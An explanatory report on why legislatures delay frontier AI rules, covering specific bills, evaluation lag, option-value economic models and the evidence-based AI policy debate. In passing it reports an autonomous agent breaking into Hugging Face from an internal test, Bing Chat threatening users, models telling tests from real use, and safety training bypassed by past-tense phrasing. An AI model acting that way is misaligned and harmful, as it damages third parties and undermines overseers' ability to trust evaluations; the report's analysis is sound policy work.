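# How uncertainty about AI delays legislation, and how lawmakers seek information before acting

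## What lawmakers do not know, and the forms that delay takes

Legislatures in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have spent several years debating rules for artificial intelligence, particularly frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Lawmakers often postpone action by holding hearings, commissioning studies, vetoing bills or pushing back the start dates of existing laws. A common reason they give is that nobody yet knows enough about the technology to write good rules for it. How much of the delay this explains is open to dispute, because legislatures also put off decisions for reasons that have little to do with missing knowledge.

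On July 23, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives. It would require companies that train frontier models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the public radio station WLRN (2026), in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* Two weeks after the bill was introduced, OpenAI (2026), in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, said it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's own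 safety rules. A model at that level can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, or carry out a novel attack given only a broad goal. The House did not vote on the bill that August, but if it had, members would have been setting duties and emergency powers for models like Astra before OpenAI knew whether Astra had reached that level.

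### Capability, harm and remedy

Lawmakers who say "we do not know enough" about AI may be unsure what the systems can do, what harm results, or which rule would reduce that harm. Each question requires different evidence, and answering one can leave the others open.

Astra is an example of uncertainty about capability. Capability evaluations can settle this kind of uncertainty. They test what an AI system can do, including dangerous things, and are run by people with full access to the model and the right tools. For Astra, the answer came fairly quickly. On September 1, 25 days after saying it could not tell whether the model met the Critical threshold, OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that further tests had convinced it that the model did. OpenAI was judging its own product against a threshold it had set itself, though it had also promised to have government agencies and outside safety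 organisations test the model.

A legislator who knows that Astra can break into well-defended systems still cannot tell how much damage to expect, since defenders can use the same model to find and fix the vulnerabilities first. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries, describes it as uncertain whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Biological weapons pose the same problem with higher stakes. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Yet it is hard to judge how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold those novices back. A trial comparing how novices perform laboratory tasks with and without a model would answer part of the question, and a study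 of how easily they could get the materials would answer another part.

AI's harms differ in scale and in how well they are documented. Near-term harms are those that AI systems already cause or plainly could cause now, such as fraud, discrimination and fake intimate images. Catastrophic risks are possible harms on a very large scale, such as mass-casualty weapons or loss of human control over AI systems. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence for harms from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future capabilities they have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They also find little systematic data on how common or severe the harm from scams and fake intimate images is, even though individual cases are plentiful. Cyberattacks belong to both categories, because criminals already use AI in them and a model at OpenAI's Critical level could considerably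 increase their scale.

Uncertainty about the remedy is the least discussed of the three. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies with very costly and commercially successful systems to keep the ability to shut them down and to report certain incidents within 15 days. It is far from clear that the bill would have covered the breach that prompted it. The bill applies to systems that a company offers to others, and companies would have to report only incidents that happen outside structured testing. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) points out that the breach began inside an internal test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer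 might reply that an attack on another company is no longer inside the test.

The FRONTIER Act also has a definitional problem. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, but Bengio and colleagues warn that such thresholds may become less effective as developers gain capability by using more computing power after training, when a model answers. Drafters can find some definitional problems with little effort by applying a bill's definitions to past incidents. But waiting alone will not show whether a rule reduces harm in practice, because researchers need to compare places and periods with the rule to others without it, which requires some legislature to have adopted it.

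### Why the evidence comes late

Academic studies of AI tend to test models that better ones have already overtaken. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) searched for papers on large language models, found 18,574 that evaluated one, and placed the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score on which GPT-5 stands at 150. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one publicly available at the time, a larger gap than that between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap widened by about 4 points a year. Its exact size is uncertain because few papers state when they ran their tests, so *Frontier Lag* estimates most of the dates. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median model still lagged, but by only 3.52 points. About half of the abstracts also drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so a legislator can mistake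 a result about a cheap, old model for a finding about the technology as a whole.

Publication delay adds to this. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a smaller audit of 40 hand-picked records, found that the newest model named in a record was typically about nine months old when the record appeared. According to the audit, older evidence can stay sound. A study of how a past model affected its users, for example, is still valid after a new model comes out. The delay mainly weakens claims about what AI can do now. In medicine, it is a particular problem for randomised trials, which are the best studies for separating cause from coincidence. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that these trials tested models more than a year older than those in the reference group of studies, while preprints used somewhat newer ones. A lawmaker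 who insists on randomised trials will therefore, at least in medicine, get evidence about older models.

Developers hold most of the data. They know what they trained a model on, what went wrong during development and how the model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves, partly for defensible reasons such as security and intellectual property. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Companies also run internal systems more capable than anything the public can use, as OpenAI did with Astra that August. By one measure, disclosure has been getting worse. Gringras and Salahshoor note that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal, fell from 58 to 40 over its past two releases.

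Even full access would leave lawmakers with incomplete information, because tests cover only part of what a system can do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" between a system's test results before release and its behaviour in the world. They cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their scores on standard tests hardly changed. In other work, researchers got round a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request into the past tense. Some models now distinguish a test from real use, so a clean result may mean only that the model behaved well during the test.

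### The Collingridge dilemma and the evidence dilemma

David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University, described the general form of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980, and it is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, people and firms have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Open-weight AI models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, are a sharp example of the late stage because no developer can recall them after release.

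Bengio and colleagues call a related choice the "evidence dilemma." AI capabilities change within months, evidence about their effects takes longer to gather, and major legislation usually takes years. A legislature that acts early on thin evidence may adopt ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to growing risks.

The two dilemmas overlap, but Collingridge worried about the technology becoming entrenched, while the evidence dilemma also includes the risk that a bad law becomes entrenched. This problem is known as lock-in, and it arises because a law is difficult to repeal or amend once it is in force. The risk of lock-in gives a cautious legislator a respectable argument for waiting, since keeping a hard-to-reverse decision open until more is known has value (economists call this the option value of waiting). The argument assumes that the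 evidence will catch up. If the gap that Gringras and Salahshoor measured keeps widening, a legislature relying on published academic studies could wait several years and be no better informed about the models then in use.

### Five forms of delay

"Delay" covers several quite different acts, and they leave a legislature in different positions.

| Form of delay | What happens | What it takes before a rule binds anyone |
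|---|---|---|
| No bill | Nobody introduces a bill, or leaders never bring one to a vote | The whole legislative process |
| Study measure | A bill, commission, task force or report request gathers information and imposes no rule on AI developers or users | The study, then a bill |
| Veto | A president or governor rejects a bill that the legislature has passed | An override, or a new bill |
| Postponed start date | Lawmakers move back the date on which an adopted law takes effect | The new date, if nobody moves it again |
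| Ban on rules at another level of government | A higher level stops a lower one from making or enforcing AI rules | An end to the ban, or rules from the higher level |

Congress provides examples of the first two forms of delay. Eleven AI bills cleared the House Science Committee in July 2026, but Saxena reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. A bipartisan House task force had already produced a report in 2024, which party leaders met with "a shrug", according to *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (WYSO public radio, 2026). California's governor vetoed a frontier AI bill in 2024, and Colorado and the European Union have postponed laws they had adopted.

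The least obvious form of delay is for one level of government to ban regulation by another. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, then cut the period to five and limited the ban to states seeking federal broadband grants. *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the Senate rejected the proposal by 99 votes to 1. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws, when Congress had made little progress. Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, need not be delay, because developers still have duties if Congress replaces state rules with its own. But the 2025 proposal would have removed state rules when no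 federal standard existed to replace them.

### Rival causes

Any claim that missing information causes these delays has to compete with at least five other explanations.

Party division is the most visible form of delay. In September 2026, several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. The Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, then demanded immediate action, while Speaker Mike Johnson told the companies to slow themselves down if they wished. WYSO reported that Republicans were also divided among themselves.

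Lobbying also tends to delay legislation, and lobbyists can cite uncertainty as a reason to wait. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, campaigns for a single national standard and asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026. He signed it anyway, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), so a request from industry does not prove influence.

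Disputes over committee jurisdiction can delay legislation even when lawmakers have no doubts about AI. Obernolte and Trahan split up their original 269-page draft because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. After the November elections, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdiction, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

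Elections can also delay legislation. The House left Washington in mid-September and did not return until after the election, and Democrats seemed content to wait for the majorities they expected and then won.

Some lawmakers oppose regulation on principle, and better evidence about a model may not change their minds. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over the world a "hoax" and favours letting the industry police itself.

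These causes are hard to tell apart in what politicians say. On September 13 Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed, which seems to mean that he wanted more information. Two days later he argued that the country would lose its lead over China if it paused AI development, and further study of the models would not obviously resolve that objection.

If ignorance were the main obstacle, the Hugging Face breach and OpenAI's finding about Astra should have shortened the delay. They coincided with a burst of new bills, but in early December *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) still found no clear consensus on what a final law should contain. Open disputes included preemption and whether to create a new Senate committee. However, a few months is a short test, and this period included an election.

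State lawmakers face the same models and the same thin evidence as Congress. Yet the states enacted 131 AI bills in 2025 out of 1,134 introduced, by the trade association's count, while Lima-Strong described Congress as largely dormant on the issue. Their shared ignorance cannot by itself explain the difference. The comparison is rough, though, because state laws have often dealt with matters such as child safety and biased algorithms, where there is more recorded harm to go on than for catastrophic risks.

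## When waiting for information pays: formal models

Missing information could sometimes justify waiting, even if it explains only part of the delay. Economists have studied when waiting is justified since the 1970s, first for dams, roads and forests and recently for AI. Their answer depends on which mistakes a decision-maker can undo and whether anyone learns anything during the wait.

### The option value of waiting

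Suppose a government is deciding whether to flood a wild valley for a dam and does not know how much people will value the valley in twenty years. It can build the dam later, but it cannot restore the valley once it is flooded. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that simply comparing the expected values of the dam and the valley undervalues the valley, because a government that preserves it can still act on what it learns later. This additional value is the option value of waiting, which environmental economists usually call quasi-option value.

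Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result in the same year, using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Planners who replace every uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they are neutral about risk, meaning that they treat a certain loss of 5 and a one-in-four chance of losing 20 as equally bad. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, gave people choices of this kind in a laboratory. The participants' behaviour strongly supported Henry's prediction that someone who expects more information will commit to less today.

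But waiting also has disadvantages. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, showed that a firm should start a project it cannot reverse only when deferring it would cost more than the information gained by waiting is worth. If no information is coming, that value is zero. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* likewise states that there is "nothing to be gained by delay" when ignorance cannot be resolved.

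People can also gain from postponement without learning anything. *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* separates the value of obtaining new information from the value that postponement has regardless of uncertainty. For example, a company saves a year of compliance costs if a law starts a year late, so it has a reason to ask for delay whether or not new evidence emerges in that time.

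The original results cover all-or-nothing decisions and cases where benefits rise in proportion to the amount invested. The effect can fail when a decision-maker can choose any amount and benefits are not proportional to it. Climate economists also found that both acting and waiting can be irreversible. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere, but money spent on cleaner power plants can't be recovered if warming turns out to be mild. AI legislation has the same structure, since passing a law can lock it in and waiting can allow irreversible harm.

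### A model in which time brings the information

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to technologies such as generative AI. In the model, each of many sectors uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will lead to a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to the technology's quality, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. A planner decides when each sector should adopt the new technology, aiming to maximize expected output minus damage.

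The planner learns by watching. Each year without a disaster leads the planner to think that one is less likely to come. In this model the planner learns at the same speed whether the whole economy uses the technology or nobody does.

In the main case, damage is at least as large as the new technology's output. The planner then switches a sector to the new technology when

αQₙ − Qₒ > μλη × [Qₒ/(ρ − gₒ) + (δ − α)Qₙ/(ρ − gₙ)]

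The left side is the sector's immediate gain from switching. Qₙ and Qₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the yearly rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The bracket is the loss, over all future years, from being stuck with the new technology. It adds the old technology's lost output to the amount by which damage (δ) exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ and the growth rates gₒ and gₙ convert these future losses to present values.

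As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows, so every sector eventually adopts it. If sectors differ only in how much damage they risk, those that risk the least adopt it first. Adoption starts slowly and typically speeds up later.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with an example that assumes a 20% initial probability of disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average, and each sector using the technology then has a 50% chance of being unable to stop using it. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the optimal time to full adoption is about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8%, the optimal time is almost 60 years.

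A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly, for two reasons. Damage grows with capability, so a disaster involving a fast-improving technology is worse. And when future output is growing quickly, the output lost to a few years' delay is small by comparison. The slowdown mainly affects the more dangerous uses. With the same numbers in the condition above, the least harmful sector switches sooner when growth is fast, after about 9 years rather than about 18. When damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption, although a gradual start remains best.

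The figures of 40 and 60 years rest on uncertain assumptions and are not forecasts. Acemoglu and Lensman obtained their 20% probability of disaster by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, and they stress that the true values are hugely uncertain. Their planner also learns in a way that may not suit AI. With these numbers, 20 years without a disaster would cut its probability from 20% to about 8%. That inference works if the technology is either permanently dangerous or permanently safe. But developers replace frontier models within months, and a year without a disaster under one model may be little evidence that a more capable successor is safe.

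The model also includes private firms, which adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use could correct this if the government set it separately for each sector. A simpler policy would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date and leave the other sectors free to use it. Acemoglu and Lensman compare this to the European Union's approach of placing heavier obligations on high-risk uses. Slow adoption is best in the model, but the government has to act early to achieve it because firms will not hold back enough by themselves.

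### A model in which use brings the information

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes how the planner learns and reaches a different policy recommendation. In his two-period model, harm is discovered only if people use the technology, and wider use makes discovery more likely. He calls this "learning by doing" and Acemoglu and Lensman's version "lab learning".

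Let b be the benefit of full adoption in one period and d the damage if the technology is harmful, with d larger than b. Let μ be the probability that it is harmful. A planner with nothing to learn adopts the technology when b exceeds μd. If adoption is reversible, however, using the technology now also reveals whether to stop. Full adoption then pays whenever

μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb)

where β is the weight the planner gives to the second period. (The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its own payoff formula gives a plus.) Take a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a β of 0.9. A planner with nothing to learn would adopt only if the probability of harm were below 25%. With learning by doing, the limit rises to about 39%. The planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the second is safe.

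If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic planner becomes more careful, because bad news would arrive too late to act on. With the same numbers, full adoption is best only when the probability of harm is below about 15%. A pessimistic planner may still want a trial. At a 27% probability of harm, the best first-period rate is a little under half of full adoption, even though a planner with nothing to learn would not adopt at all. Under lab learning, the planner never has a reason to adopt sooner in order to learn, so learning either leaves first-period adoption unchanged or, when adoption is irreversible and the planner is optimistic, delays it.

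Which version fits AI depends on the question. Gans accepts that laboratory testing works for drugs, building materials and many physical products, but it works less well when a technology changes how people behave. Generative AI might demotivate students at first and later give them better ways to learn, and no test before release would show both effects. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument, adds the harms of misinformation and of replacing workers. Tests before release can answer many questions about capability, as they did for Astra, but questions about harm more often need evidence from use.

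Gans's argument for faster adoption is much weaker for catastrophic risks. If the damage in the example rises from 4 to 100, the planner adopts only when the probability of harm is below about 2%. The planner can respond only after people have suffered the first period's damage, and a mass-casualty weapon could kill many people in that time. Gans has more ordinary harms in mind, such as job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. His policy advice is also milder than "accelerate" suggests. In Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, he recommended more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that harms appear while it is still possible to limit them.

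### When the thing postponed is a law

In both models the planner decides how fast the technology spreads, and the cautious choice is to slow it down. But when a legislature postpones a law, companies keep building and selling AI. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, adoption then runs at the pace firms prefer, which is too fast when they do not bear all the damage. Their model supports delaying the use of AI in dangerous sectors, and it would be a mistake to cite it as an argument for delaying regulation.

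Gans's model gives more support for waiting to legislate, but only if the law would stop the use that reveals the technology's harms. A broad ban would stop that use, while a duty to report incidents would let it continue and make the harms easier to see.

The option value of waiting can still be a reason to delay a law, because lock-in could keep a bad rule adopted in haste in place for years. A repeal bill has to get through the same committees, votes and possible vetoes as the original law. Companies that have paid to comply may also come to like a rule that burdens new competitors.

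Drafters can reduce lock-in, for instance by having a law expire unless the legislature renews it, but this can discourage investment. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, explains that firms cannot recover most of what they invest, which makes their investment especially sensitive to risk. A government that wants firms to invest needs stable and credible policy. A company might reasonably hesitate to build a testing laboratory to satisfy a law that could expire in two years.

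Harm from AI can be harder to undo than any statute, for instance when people have already downloaded the open-weight model that causes it. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, argue that anyone who thinks transformative AI is possible should support radical efforts to keep governments' options open. Waiting does not necessarily keep them open, because a legislature that has no reports from developers and no staff able to evaluate models may have few options when it wants to act.

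### A worked example

An invented two-period example shows how much these details matter. A rule costs 4 in each period it is in force and prevents all harm. Without the rule, a dangerous technology causes 20 in harm per period, and a safe one causes none. The technology is dangerous with probability 0.25, so the expected harm without a rule is 5 per period. With probability q, everyone learns the truth after the first period. Costs in both periods count equally.

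Suppose first that nobody can repeal the rule. Acting now costs 4 in each period, or 8 in total. Waiting costs 5 in the first period. With probability q, the legislature then learns whether the technology is dangerous and adopts the rule only if it is, at an expected cost of 0.25 × 4 = 1. If it doesn't learn this, it adopts the rule anyway, because 4 is less than 5. The total expected cost of waiting is 5 + q × 1 + (1 − q) × 4 = 9 − 3q, which is less than 8 only if q exceeds 1/3.

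If the legislature can repeal the rule, it can use the news just as well after acting now as after waiting. The rule costs 4 in the first period and then stays unless the technology proves safe, so the total cost is 8 − 3q. At every value of q, this is 1 less than the cost of waiting, because the first period's expected harm exceeds the cost of the rule by 1.

Now suppose that harm which begins in the first period cannot be undone, so a dangerous technology causes a loss of 20 in the second period whatever the legislature does. Waiting then brings a loss of 5 + 5 = 10 and is never the best choice, whatever the value of q, because the news comes too late to be useful.

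| Situation | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The legislature cannot repeal the rule | 8 | 9 − 3q | Waiting, if q exceeds 1/3 |
| The legislature can repeal the rule | 8 − 3q | 9 − 3q | Acting now |
| First-period harm persists | 8, or 8 − 3q with repeal | 10 | Acting now |

A legislature can also raise q by passing a reporting law. Suppose again that the rule is impossible to repeal, and that q is only 0.2. Waiting without a reporting law costs 8.4, so acting now is better at 8. A reporting law that costs 0.5 and raises q to 0.8 lowers the total cost of waiting to 7.1, including the cost of the law, which makes waiting the best choice. The law has to raise q above 0.5 for this to work, because at q = 0.5 waiting with the law costs 8, the same as acting now. Whether actual reporting laws raise q nearly that much has to be judged from evidence on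 those laws.

If the rule can be repealed, the legislature does best to adopt both measures at once, at a cost of 6.1. The reporting law is useful here because it helps the legislature drop an unnecessary rule sooner. So people who don't want to delay regulation may also support such a law.

The example optimistically assumes that the rule prevents all of the harm. If it prevented less than four-fifths, its expected saving would be below 4 per period, and adopting it without further information would not be worthwhile. Lawmakers who agree about the danger can therefore still have good reason to wait if they doubt how well the rule would work.

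### Where real legislatures break the assumptions

The example gives everyone the same probability of danger, but people disagree about that probability for frontier AI. In this example, a legislator's own estimate would often settle the choice before any evidence came in. If the rule can't be repealed, a legislator who puts the probability below 1/5 should wait whatever the value of q. One who puts it above 1/3 should act now, even if the truth is certain to come out after the first period. The prospect of better information affects the decision only for those in the narrow range between. Two legislators could therefore agree about how much next year's research will reveal and still vote differently.

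In the model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), developers and regulators have different expectations about risk, and regulators cannot see what developers really expect. A tax meant to make developers pay for the harm they cause therefore fails to produce the best outcome. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a restricted trial, then use the trial's results to release or withdraw the system. This helps with disagreement that testing can resolve, but a legislature must first create a regulator with the power to withhold a system.

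The models also assume a single decision-maker who bears every cost. In practice, developers pay much of the cost of a rule, while other people suffer most of the harm. A lawmaker who listens mainly to developers will see that waiting saves 4 in the first period but may hardly notice the expected harm of 5. A bill also needs the agreement of both chambers of Congress and normally the president, and any of them can stop it. The planner in the models waits because waiting costs less, but a divided legislature can wait without anyone deciding to. This is probably the largest difference between the models and Congress, and it makes a long delay poor evidence that waiting was worthwhile.

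The assumption that information arrives on its own also fails for legislatures, but only in part. Some information does arrive without a law, as OpenAI's finding about Astra did. But the growing lag in academic studies could keep q low for a legislature that relies on them, and waiting will not produce evidence on whether a rule works unless another jurisdiction tries it.

Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers an extreme case in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information, using the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. In that case, the usual argument for holding back can disappear. For AI, this could favour releasing a system to learn about its harms, or adopting a rule to learn about its effects. Lawmakers can often learn about a rule's effects from one state or a short trial period, without a permanent national commitment.

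Finally, legislators in these models always act on what they learn. Suppose instead that in the second period the legislature does what the evidence supports with probability r and otherwise leaves things as they are. With a rule that nobody can repeal, the expected loss from waiting becomes 10 − r(1 + 3q). Even if the truth is certain to come out, waiting is better than acting now only if r exceeds 50%. With the reporting law in place and q at 0.8, r has to exceed about 74%.

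The same inertia can keep an unnecessary rule in place, so it also weakens the case for acting now and repealing later. In this example, if the legislature can repeal the rule but is as unreliable at repealing rules as at enacting them, acting now costs 8 − 3qr, which is still less than waiting costs at every value of q and r. If danger were less likely, waiting could cost less, because an unneeded rule would then be the more likely mistake.

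Nobody has measured r for AI legislation, and it surely varies between legislatures. Party leaders received the House task force's 2024 report coolly, which suggests that r may be low in Congress, although one report is weak evidence. A legislator who asks for another year of study should be able to say which findings would change their vote, and why the legislature could pass a bill after that year if it cannot pass one now.

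## How much evidence to demand: the dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Asking which findings would change a legislator's vote means asking for a standard of proof, which is how much evidence of a risk the legislature demands before it adopts a rule. In the worked example above, if nothing more can be learned, the rule is worth adopting once the chance of danger exceeds 20%. If the harm were 200 instead of 20, the threshold would fall to 2%. Few scientists would call either figure proof of danger. The right standard depends on how bad each mistake would be, so the same evidence can justify one rule and be too weak for another.

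Since 2024, researchers have argued about how much evidence lawmakers should require before regulating AI, mostly under the name "evidence-based AI policy". Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, argued that evidence of a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before lawmakers adopt "highly committal policy". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, replied that too high a standard makes the missing evidence harder to get.

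### The case for a high standard

People who want a high standard argue that rules written on speculation miss their target, burden useful work and are hard to repeal.

Bommasani and colleagues warn that major legislation may do more harm than good if lawmakers do not clearly understand the risk. They note that the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI set thresholds for the computing power used in training without solid evidence for the numbers. They want researchers to measure marginal risk, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technologies such as search engines. If a novice could use a search engine to find the same weapon-making instructions that an AI model provides, a rule on AI models would impose a burden but prevent little harm.

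Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers whom Casper and colleagues quote, make a more basic objection. They consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical system about as capable as a person across most tasks) because no past data exist to calibrate the estimate. If they are right, nobody can meaningfully estimate a figure like the 2% in the example above.

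For some risks, waiting for data means waiting for a catastrophe. The AI newsletter Transformer points out that, ideally, nobody will ever have real-world evidence of an AI disaster. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues describe those successes as one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. Lawmakers can use evidence other than past harm. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and historical experience as evidence. Research on the ozone hole and global warming also began with predictions, which led people to look for the damage.

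This answers only half of the argument, though, because tests and models can show that a danger exists without showing that a particular rule would prevent it. Lawmakers can also respond to a real event with a rule that doesn't address the problem, as the drafters of the AI Kill Switch Act may have done after the Hugging Face breach.

Some kinds of rules burden useful work more than others. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner. For example, if a government required developers to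 register large models and set the threshold badly, some companies would do unnecessary paperwork.

Registration is an easy case, but an outside risk assessment takes expert time and access to company secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly committed to the most burdensome practices, such as risk assessments. That reply is good for the largest developers but weaker for smaller companies that a badly drawn threshold might cover. European Union law offers a more exact test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) explains that EU measures must be suitable, necessary and balanced, so a regulator has to show that the information is worth the burden of producing it.

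Laws can be hard to repeal, which is a real drawback, but they are also slow to pass. Transformer warns that if lawmakers start work only when a dangerous capability appears and then take 24 months, the law may arrive too late. The precautionary principle goes further. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) applies a version in which a lack of scientific consensus should not delay preventive measures against irreversible harm. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of US state policy reports, describes a stronger version, in which the promoters of a technology must show that its benefits justify its spread.

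But moving the burden of proof only changes who loses when evidence is lacking, without producing any more of it, and a strict version could block useful systems whose safety nobody can prove. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* also accepts that not every imaginable risk deserves resources. Its fairly modest practical conclusion is that weak evidence calls for policies that gather more evidence, such as independent risk assessments and incident reporting.

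A single standard of evidence for all AI rules therefore makes little sense. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that people assessing an AI system decide what evidence they will require before testing it, where possible, and justify that requirement by how severe errors would be, whether they could be reversed, and what alternatives exist. A legislature that did the same would demand much more evidence for a ban than for a duty to report incidents.

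### What Bommasani and colleagues want

In their 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues demand a "high evidentiary standard," but the rest of the statement does not support reading this as advice to wait. They call for more transparency from developers and for an early-warning system that combines laboratory tests of dangerous capabilities with reports of misuse after release. They also want researchers and policymakers to write a "blueprint" that matches possible findings, such as a specific model capability, to candidate policy responses. People who disagree about how likely a large AI cyberattack is could still agree in advance on what to do if a model showed the ability to carry one out.

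In July 2025 Bommasani and 19 other scholars developed these ideas in the journal *Science*. They set no single test of credible evidence, because fields differ. Bommasani explained in Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that health policy may rely on randomised trials, while economic policy may accept forecasts. The scholars also do not treat peer review as the only mark of quality. They offer the International AI Safety Report as a starting point, since its writers judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it discusses its methods and limits. That report has only partial evidence on some risks, such as biological attacks and loss of control, and the scholars see experts' disagreement about them as a reason to produce evidence faster.

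Most of their proposals would produce it:

- Governments would encourage testing before release, including by outsiders, and testers would publish how much time and access they had and whether the developer paid them.
- Large AI companies would have to disclose more about their safety practices, to the public as well as to governments.
- Governments would monitor harm after release. No precise standard yet exists for who must report an incident, to whom, or what counts as one.
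- A "safe harbor" would protect good-faith outside researchers. To measure how easily someone could misuse a model, researchers often have to get round its safeguards, which usually breaks the developer's terms of service and can lead to a ban or a lawsuit.

They also recommend strengthening society's defences against dangers that exist even without AI. Better software security, for example, would help whether or not AI makes cyberattacks worse, so legislators can support it without proof that AI adds to the risk. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that the aim was "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence", and acknowledged that others had used demands for evidence to block regulation.

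Neither the 2024 statement nor the *Science* paper specifies how strong the evidence must be before a restrictive rule is justified, and the blueprint remains a proposal for others to carry out. Casper and colleagues call the 2024 milestones "unworkably vague". They point out that a public database of AI risks arguably met the first milestone, a taxonomy of risks, before the statement appeared. If nobody can tell when a milestone has been reached, an opponent of regulation can always claim that it has not.

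### What Casper and colleagues want

Casper and colleagues see the existing evidence as skewed, partly because companies choose what to reveal. When Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a language model to stop making openly harmful statements about a demographic group, but subtler biases remain in the words and ideas it associates with different people. One review found that many tests meant to measure a model's harmlessness mostly reflected its general capability.

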